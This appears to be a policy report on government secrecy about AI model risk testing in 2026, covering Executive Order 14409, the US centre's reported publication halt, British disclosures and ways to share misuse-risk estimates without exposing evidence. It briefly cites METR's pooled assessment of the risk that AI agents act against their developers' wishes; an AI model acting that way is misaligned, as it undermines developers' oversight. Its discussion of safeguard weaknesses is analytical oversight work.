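Even if every developer waived confidentiality, governments would keep some results secret. Publishing a result might help attackers, spoil a test that officials want to reuse, or reveal how an intelligence agency learned something. It might also embarrass a minister or a company the government is courting. Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart because officials can cite security for any of them.

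### What each reason covers

Publishing a test result can help an attacker if it includes the method. A full account of how testers got a chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax could be nearly as dangerous as the recipe. The number of hours they needed would be much less useful to a terrorist. But even a number alone could show criminals which model is worth paying for, so publishing G might raise N in the formula.

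A test loses its value once its questions get into training data, and a developer that knew the exact score at which the government becomes concerned could tune its model to fall just short. These are good reasons to withhold the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but publishing a model's score reveals neither.

Intelligence sources matter mostly for N and p. Suppose a government's published estimate assumes that four groups are trying to make a biological weapon, and next year's assumes five. A group that thought nobody knew about it might conclude that it has an informer. Analysts can make the figure less precise, as the NCSC does when it calls something "highly likely", but the estimate is then less useful.

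A government may also want to use the AI capabilities it is measuring. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told American national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that plans to use a model against foreign networks has little reason to announce how well it works.

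| Reason for silence | What it justifies hiding | Does it justify hiding a finished risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing attackers | Jailbreaks, exploits, laboratory details | Rarely |
| Spoiling tests | Questions, perhaps thresholds | No |
| Exposing sources or the state's own methods | Who is trying, how officials know, what agencies can do | Sometimes, especially if few groups are trying |
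| Politics | Nothing | No |

### Executive Order 14409

The American government took a large step towards secrecy on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, 60 days to set up two things.

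The order includes a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies can share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public.

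The order also includes a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, so the government has to protect the companies' secrets as well as its own.

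An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump dropped it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. Thirty days is plenty for a test like Zero Energy but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

The order also states that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or any other official permission that a developer must get before releasing a model. Officials keep their other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center says the department apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' restrictions. A developer can therefore refuse the voluntary review but can't be sure of keeping its product on sale.

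### The reported halt to publication

The US centre, called CAISI until the autumn, has only an indirect role in the order. The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST, the centre's parent body.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

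A temporary pause made some sense on security grounds, because officials had not yet decided which tests and thresholds to classify and could reasonably want to hold back results until they had. That argument no longer applied once the framework was finished at the start of August.

The Journal's report also gives reason to suspect a turf war. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. According to a later report, relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Cairncross had been invited to co-manage the centre in the spring, so he may have been restricting a body he was also helping to run. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

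An earlier deletion is harder to explain on security grounds. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The section announced the agreements but contained no exploits, test questions or secret sources, and the news was already public.

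Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers, and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He defended publication in general, but both CAISI evaluations he cited were of models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

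### What the centre has published since

The halt was not complete. CAISI finished its assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out six days later. The centre's assessments that are known to be public look like this:

| Date | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the UK institute | United States |
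| December 2024 | OpenAI o1, with the UK institute | United States |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | China |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *June 2026* | *Reported halt* | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | China |

The table supports the view that publication continued mainly for foreign models, and it suggests that this pattern began before the halt. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking both came out in 2025, before anyone had told the centre to stop publishing. The June instruction may have stopped forthcoming reports on American models, but outsiders had already gone a year and a half without seeing a full one.

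The difference has ordinary explanations. The centre can test an open-weight model without a confidentiality agreement. The administration also told the centre, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models as appropriate.

Danger to the public is a weaker explanation for what the centre withholds. CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help build exploits, and the joint assessment found the same of Kimi K3. Those findings point attackers to free models that will help them, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. An American company, by contrast, can fix a closed model before testers publish its flaw. If the centre withheld findings to avoid helping attackers, it should find those on closed American models easier to release. The strongest objection is that publishing the GLM-5.2 finding adds little danger, because an attacker could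 learn the same thing by trying the model for an afternoon.

Results for American models do appear as points of comparison, as Claude Opus 4.6's did in the GLM-5.2 report. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI say that four closed models already on sale had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, but they don't name the four in the text. Readers can therefore see how capable the leading American models are, but not which company's is strongest.

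Even the assessments of Chinese models have become narrower. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the blocked reports and CAISI's reported decision to stop publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Propaganda has little to do with misuse as defined here, but the omission is informative because a finding that a chatbot repeats a government's slogans would not help a hacker, so security is probably not the reason for withholding it.

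By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That claim is too sweeping for the summer, given the two July assessments, and the centre's judgement that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model was also public by late September. The claim may be fair for the autumn, but the centre's web page is little help in checking it, since the news list on NIST's site in late November included GLM-5.2 but not Kimi K3.

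### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been finished by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House didn't plan to release it, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

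Officials have classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework itself is unclassified, as The Next Web pointed out, but they chose not to publish it.

Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that it was never going to be the right tool for the Chinese models Kimi K3 or Qwen. Because the framework excludes open models, it misses the cheap ones that, according to the NCSC, criminals were using that autumn.

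Companies had practical complaints. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that firms left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, wanted proper public rules. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and said that secret, voluntary rules couldn't regulate such an important technology.

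The White House gave no reason. One possible reason is security, since the framework may describe how agencies store and protect unreleased models, but officials could black out those passages. The rest, such as who may apply and what happens when the 30 days run out, seems unlikely to help an attacker. Semafor's sources said officials also planned a public event to promote the framework, which suggests they didn't regard its existence as sensitive.

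A month later, on 9 September, Axios reported that companies still didn't know how to approach the government, who reviews the models or what counts as a covered model. Without that definition, an outsider estimating misuse risk can't tell why a new model came out with no mention of a review. The NSA may have judged it to be below the threshold, the developer may have declined to submit it, or the government may have tested it and said nothing.

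The non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, participants and legal authority, and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records lose value within weeks, because new models were already going through the secret review. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

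### What happens to biology?

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention biology or chemistry. The NSA's threshold depends on hacking ability alone, and the order doesn't require anyone to test whether a covered model could help make a weapon from a virus. The "national security risks" in the leaked definition could include biology, but outsiders can't confirm that.

The gap is smaller for general-purpose models, which tend to improve at everything together. If a company's newest model is unusually good at virology, it will probably also pass a hacking threshold. But the agencies would then review its hacking ability, using specialists in computer security. Tools built only for biology, such as models that design proteins, would not come near a hacking threshold, and those with public weights are also outside the framework.

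The US centre is still supposed to cover biosecurity and chemical weapons through unclassified evaluations, but under the reported halt the results may not be published. Biology could then be covered by neither the new classified process nor public reports. Other agencies may be running secret biological tests, since the centre's agreements with developers allow for classified work, but no public document shows how many models any such tests have covered. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains one biological result, which is that the model's safeguards block fewer sensitive questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

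Secrecy is also easiest to justify in biology. Defences against a new virus take far longer to develop than a software fix, so a report listing which laboratory problems a model solves would help an attacker for years. That is a reason to withhold such details, but the uplift figure that UK AISI published for virus protocols contains no instructions anyone could follow.

### Britain kept naming models

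UK AISI tests models from the same American companies. After the reported halt in Washington, it kept publishing results under the models' names, from the August incident report to the Zero Energy results in December. Americans had to rely on the UK for a government account of how well GPT-6.2 Astra can hack.

The same contrast appears in the developers' documents. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Secrecy is one possible reason, but UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

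British openness has limits too. Ministers have refused to comment on individual tests, and UK AISI publishes voluntarily, so a different government could decide not to.

Britain's decision to publish test results also makes American secrecy less effective. If the NSA classifies its finding that a model can take over a company network, and UK AISI then reports that the model did so in 12 of 12 attempts, classification has kept very little from a hostile state. It would mostly prevent American researchers from comparing the two official tests. The US government would also have a motive to keep new models from Britain, though no evidence shows that this motive prompted the administration's reported request to developers.

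### Freedom-of-information law

Commercial exemptions protect what companies hand over, and separate ones cover security. They leave officials much less obliged to explain themselves.

| Exemption | What it covers | Do officials have to weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 23 | Information from, or relating to, listed security bodies such as GCHQ | No |
| UK, section 24 | Other information, if withholding it is necessary for national security | Yes |
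| UK, section 27 | Information that would harm relations with another country, or that another country gave in confidence | Yes |
| UK, section 38 | Information likely to endanger someone's health or safety | Yes |
| US, Exemption 1 | Properly classified information | No |
| US, Exemption 3 | Information that another law protects, such as the one covering the NSA's activities | No |

Section 23 creates an awkward trade-off for UK AISI because it still applies to information from the intelligence agencies after they share it. An estimate that used GCHQ's count of ransomware gangs would probably be more accurate than one based on public records, but a member of the public would be much less likely to obtain it.

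In the United States, the choice of agency has a similar effect. An unclassified CAISI report on a model's hacking ability has neither of the two American protections in the table. The same finding from the NSA would probably have both, because a 1959 law shields the agency's activities whether or not they are classified. Executive Order 14409 therefore moved the central judgement about dangerous models to an agency that can refuse almost any records request. Protect Democracy's lawsuit names the White House cyber office, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury, but not the NSA.

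A 2009 executive order forbids American officials to classify information to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. The rule is hard for outsiders to enforce, because they would have to see a document to know why officials classified it. It also doesn't apply to unclassified documents that officials decline to publish, such as the testing framework.

### Does the secrecy protect anyone?

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it lets governments warn likely victims early, so they can repair their systems. Publishing the warning on the first day would also alert criminals, who might move faster than the victims. This argument no longer applies once the repairs are finished, or once the model goes on sale and anyone can test it. Neither the order nor anything known about the framework sets either point as the date for publishing results.

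Secrecy might also make officials more honest with one another. An analyst may soften an estimate if they know a company's lawyers will read it. Classifying the estimate avoids that pressure, but the analyst can still face pressure from inside the government.

The main harm of withholding is that errors go undetected. Suppose an estimate contains one serious fault, such as a computing limit that hid most of a model's ability, and each reader with the right expertise has a 20% chance of noticing it. Three cleared reviewers would have about a 49% chance of finding it, and 15 independent readers about a 96% chance. Real readers share blind spots, so the second figure is too high, but the larger group would still be more likely to find the fault. Openness has already helped outsiders judge UK AISI's work, because the institute disclosed its set-up mistake on Zero Energy and they could discount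 the result.

An unchecked estimate does more damage when a government acts on it. The Commerce Department took two models away from their users in June. Outsiders could not judge whether the loophole was serious or whether the company that reported it had exaggerated, so the public could not tell whether the decision was sound.

The US government's publications on Iraq in 2002 are a precedent for releasing only part of a secret estimate. That October, American intelligence agencies wrote a classified assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. It recorded disagreements, including the Energy Department's view that some aluminium tubes were probably not meant for enriching uranium. The public version, issued the same month, left out many of the caveats and didn't name the agencies that disagreed. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the main judgements were overstated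 or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, which readers of the public version had no way to find out in 2002.

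## How could an institute share its estimate without breaking confidence?

An institute could publish its conclusion and keep the evidence secret. It would probably be most useful to publish rough ranges for G and L, the two factors that access reveals, once a model is on sale. Outsiders could combine these ranges with their own figures for attackers and damage. Nobody is known to have tried this for AI misuse, so the evidence on how such arrangements work comes from other AI risks and from banks, nuclear plants and medicines.

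### A range without the evidence

The simplest option is to publish only the estimate and its uncertainty range, such as "this model adds between $0.6 million and $160 million of harm a year". Outsiders would learn how large the institute thinks the problem is, while the tests, the developer's documents and any intelligence about attackers would stay secret. The developer would probably object, because it could rebut a damaging number only by disclosing its own secrets.

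An institute could give a probability for each risk band. In the earlier worked example, an institute with both access and intelligence on attackers would give 9% for less than $1 million, 41% for $1–10 million, 41% for $10–100 million and 9% for more. A single band, such as "$1 million to $10 million", would be easier to read but would usually overstate the institute's certainty. Even a tenfold band centred on that institute's best guess has only about a 50% chance of containing the true harm.

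Bands also mislead near their edges, because they don't show how close an estimate is to the cutoff. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

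The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, uses confidential loan records to estimate how much each of the largest banks would lose in an imagined severe recession, and publishes the results by bank name. Banking associations sued in December 2024, partly because they couldn't see enough of how the Fed reached its figures, and an AI developer might make the same complaint. But the Fed can compel banks to supply data and can check its models against past recessions, while an institute relies on what developers volunteer and has almost no record of AI-assisted attacks to check against.

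### Pooled results

An institute can also publish only the combined results from many models. UK AISI did this with two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government published partly to "cut through hype", according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. The report showed how fast capabilities were rising, but often didn't identify the product behind a result.

Companies may allow an institute to publish more when the result isn't about them alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives a pooled assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

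Nuclear security offers a close precedent. Under a 2005 law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages regular mock attacks on nuclear power plants and reports the results to Congress in classified and unclassified versions. The unclassified version gives totals, such as how many exercises took place and how many of them revealed failures, but leaves out the details that would help a real attacker.

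Pooling works better for nuclear plants than for AI developers because there are dozens of plants, while only three developers are known to give UK AISI early access to their core models. If the institute published the three developers' average L as 0.2, a company that knew its own was 0.1 could work out that the other two averaged 0.25. The plants also defend against the same officially specified attacker, so their failures are roughly comparable, and the regulator can order repairs.

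A developer with strong safeguards would have reason to object to an average that hid its advantage. Pooling also removes the comparison between models, where an institute's access helps most. But even an average L would improve on SaferAI's assumption that safeguards stop nothing.

### A secret report with a public summary

METR tried this with Anthropic in 2026, estimating how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on internal data about performance, computing and staffing, as well as employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

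Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals and to tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know which important evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusion.

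METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. UK AISI could do the same for misuse. OpenAI has a fuller internal version of the safeguards section in its GPT-5.6 system card. The institute could read both versions and publish a short judgement on whether the public one gives a fair impression.

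Drug regulation shows why that check matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its scientists' reviews of new drugs it approves, leaving out trade secrets such as the manufacturing process. For decades it kept most rejection letters confidential and left any announcement to the company. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 of those letters with the companies' press releases. The releases matched only 14% of the letters' statements about what was wrong, and in 11 cases the company had issued no release. AI companies likewise choose what to disclose in their system cards.

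The comparison with drug trials fails because, for an AI model, the evidence itself has to stay secret. A doctor can judge whether a drug works without knowing how the company makes it, but the evidence for L is the weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Publishing those weaknesses could help people get around the safeguards, a risk that publishing a drug trial doesn't carry.

### California's filings

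California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, created a legal channel for confidential risk assessments. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

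The office must limit access to the filings to staff who need the information, and the state's public-records law doesn't apply to them. Officials may pass the filings to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymised, pooled information, but the report will cover only safety incidents, not the risks that developers expected.

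The filings are still a useful template for an institute. They cover models that a developer keeps for itself, which neither the British nor the American institute is known to see routinely. The law protects the filings without a separate contract for each company, and the summaries arrive on a schedule instead of when a developer chooses to share them. Their weakness for estimating misuse risk is that a summary needn't include a probability, and emergency officials may lack the expertise to question one. An institute that received the same filings could compare them with its own tests and publish a pooled range.

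### Reviewers with clearance

Officials could also give a few outsiders full access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

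The proposal would have the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers they assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early.

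The scores and thresholds would stay classified, so the public would know only that someone outside the deciding agencies had checked them. This check would still make errors less likely to go unnoticed. But if each reviewer had a 20% chance of finding a serious fault, as in the earlier example, it would take 11 reviewers to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The agency might object to sharing its authority, and developers might object to any delay. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but considers it manageable because the centres are already under contract. Its argument that the centres are independent is weaker. They don't rely on AI companies, but the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency, is their main customer, and an assessor might hesitate to tell it that a classified test was badly designed. Adding a few university researchers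 with clearances would help.

### The last word on publication

An institute could insist on agreements that let it decide what to publish. METR got something close to this in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six of its researchers company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did this because it wanted public accountability for its decisions but couldn't publish all the relevant information, some of which could help malicious actors or competitors.

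The terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto a publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. These terms give METR much more freedom to publish than it had in the assessment it began in August, when Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public.

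An institute could make an agreement with AI companies like the one many universities have with drug companies that sponsor their clinical trials. The drug company gets a fixed period, often 30 to 60 days, to read a paper and ask for the removal of its confidential information, but it can't block the results. An institute could add an independent arbitrator for disputes.

Developers would object most to a contract that let the institute publish its estimates, and UK AISI has no legal power to make them sign one. A company could also respond by giving the institute less access, which would leave it free to publish but make its estimates worse. Such a contract could not bind the intelligence agencies, so the institute would still need their approval to publish an estimate that used their count of attackers.

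### Sealed estimates

An institute could write down an estimate now and prove later that it hadn't changed it. It would run the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long document from the string, but if the document contained only a whole-number percentage, a stranger could try all 101 possibilities and find the one that matches. The document should therefore include some random text. When the institute releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match.

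Until then, outsiders would learn only that an estimate existed. Afterwards they could score it against events and against public forecasts from the same date. The institute would have to number its sealed estimates and announce the opening dates in advance, so that it couldn't quietly leave the inaccurate ones closed. Officials might object to having their mistakes exposed. Intelligence agencies would object to opening anything that revealed a source, so the method suits checkable forecasts, such as when an open model will first beat Zero Energy.

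Security researchers who can't yet safely describe a software flaw already publish a hash of the description, so they can later prove they had found it. No AI institute is known to have done this with a risk estimate, but UK AISI could start with the plans its staff already write before each test, which would take little extra work. If it published a hash of each plan, and the plan itself a year later, outsiders could see which claims it had expected to make but never published.

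### Giving outsiders only G and L

Suppose UK AISI tests the model from the worked example and tells outside modellers only its 90% ranges for G (0.47 to 2.1) and L (0.11 to 0.35). The modellers supply their own N, p and H. Their range for the added harm narrows from $0.2–500 million a year to $0.4–250 million. This is the same narrowing the institute got from its access, and the modellers get it without seeing a transcript, a jailbreak or a developer's document.

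| What the institute publishes | Added harm: median times or divided by | Ratio between two models: median times or divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 31 |
| A threefold band for G and another for L | 27 | 6 |
| Ranges for G and L | 25 | 4 |
| One range for G × L | 25 | 4 |

The second row assumes that the institute reports only which band its best guess falls into, such as 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 1. This would make outsiders' estimate only slightly worse, because the rounding error is small compared with the uncertainty about attackers and damage. In the last row, the institute publishes the product of G and L without giving either number, which is enough because the formula uses only that product. This would hide whether the model is strong with good safeguards or weaker with poor ones. But outsiders couldn't estimate the harm if someone stole the model's weights, because L would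 then be 1 and they would need to know G.

The ranges could reveal protected facts in several ways:

- **The model's strength before release.** A high G would tell competitors what is coming. The institute can avoid this by waiting until the model is on sale.
- **The easiest model to misuse.** Criminals could move to whichever model had the highest L. A delay would give the developer time to fix its safeguards, and bands would blur small differences.
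- **An unrepaired hole.** If L rose from 0.1 to 0.4 just after an update, attackers would know that the update had broken something. Publishing on a fixed schedule, after repairs, would make this harder to spot.
- **The number of attackers.** Suppose the institute also published a total estimate of $6 million, based on a secret count of attempts. With G × L at 0.2, success without AI at 5% and harm per success at $50 million, anyone could divide and find that the count was 12.

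The last leak is the most serious because it would expose an intelligence agency's figure through numbers that look harmless separately. The institute should publish the total or the factors, but not both, unless it makes the ranges so wide that dividing the total by the factors would reveal nothing.

Modellers would also need a separate range for each type of attacker, and the institute could sort attackers by the RAND scale SaferAI already uses. Outsiders would inherit any mistake in the tests, such as a token limit that was too low, and a narrow range would make them too confident.

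The developer with the highest L would probably object to publication. The institute's own staff might also object, because they would have to turn a result such as "12 runs out of 12" into a judgement about real attacks. The institutes aren't known to publish that step now, and outsiders have to guess at it with less information.

### New testing bodies

Two proposals from the heads of AI companies would create new testers, and these would face the same question about what to publish. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would share frontier models with it for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them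 before going on sale in the United States. The body would cover open and closed models from any country, work with the US National Laboratories on national security tests, and eventually write its own secret tests.

Industry would mostly fund Hassabis's proposed watchdog, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis hoped to have it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees FINRA.

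The plan has since moved away from government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three intended to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. A private body would have no obvious way to learn N from intelligence agencies, and the companies it tested would pay for it.

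Hassabis asks developers to publish model cards but doesn't specify what the body would publish. If it announced only which models passed, that would amount to a risk band with two values, based on tests of capability rather than harm. FINRA publishes the disciplinary records of named brokers, so a body that followed its example would at least name the models that failed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a government regulator. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that he wanted a federal agency able to block a model's release from its first day. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and, more generally, pace frontier development.

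His company's plans are more explicit about publication. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its policy framework from June, would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. That would give outsiders a second opinion on that evidence, but the evaluator wouldn't have to provide a risk estimate.

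Evaluators inside a company could also learn more about L than either institute, if they saw records of blocked requests and closed accounts. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a second team of evaluators, acknowledges that no standards exist for what such people should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence is less clear than METR's. Anthropic can make METR remove customer data, so a law would need to state that evaluators may publish overall figures, such as the share of attempted misuse that got past the safeguards. These figures wouldn't identify any customer.
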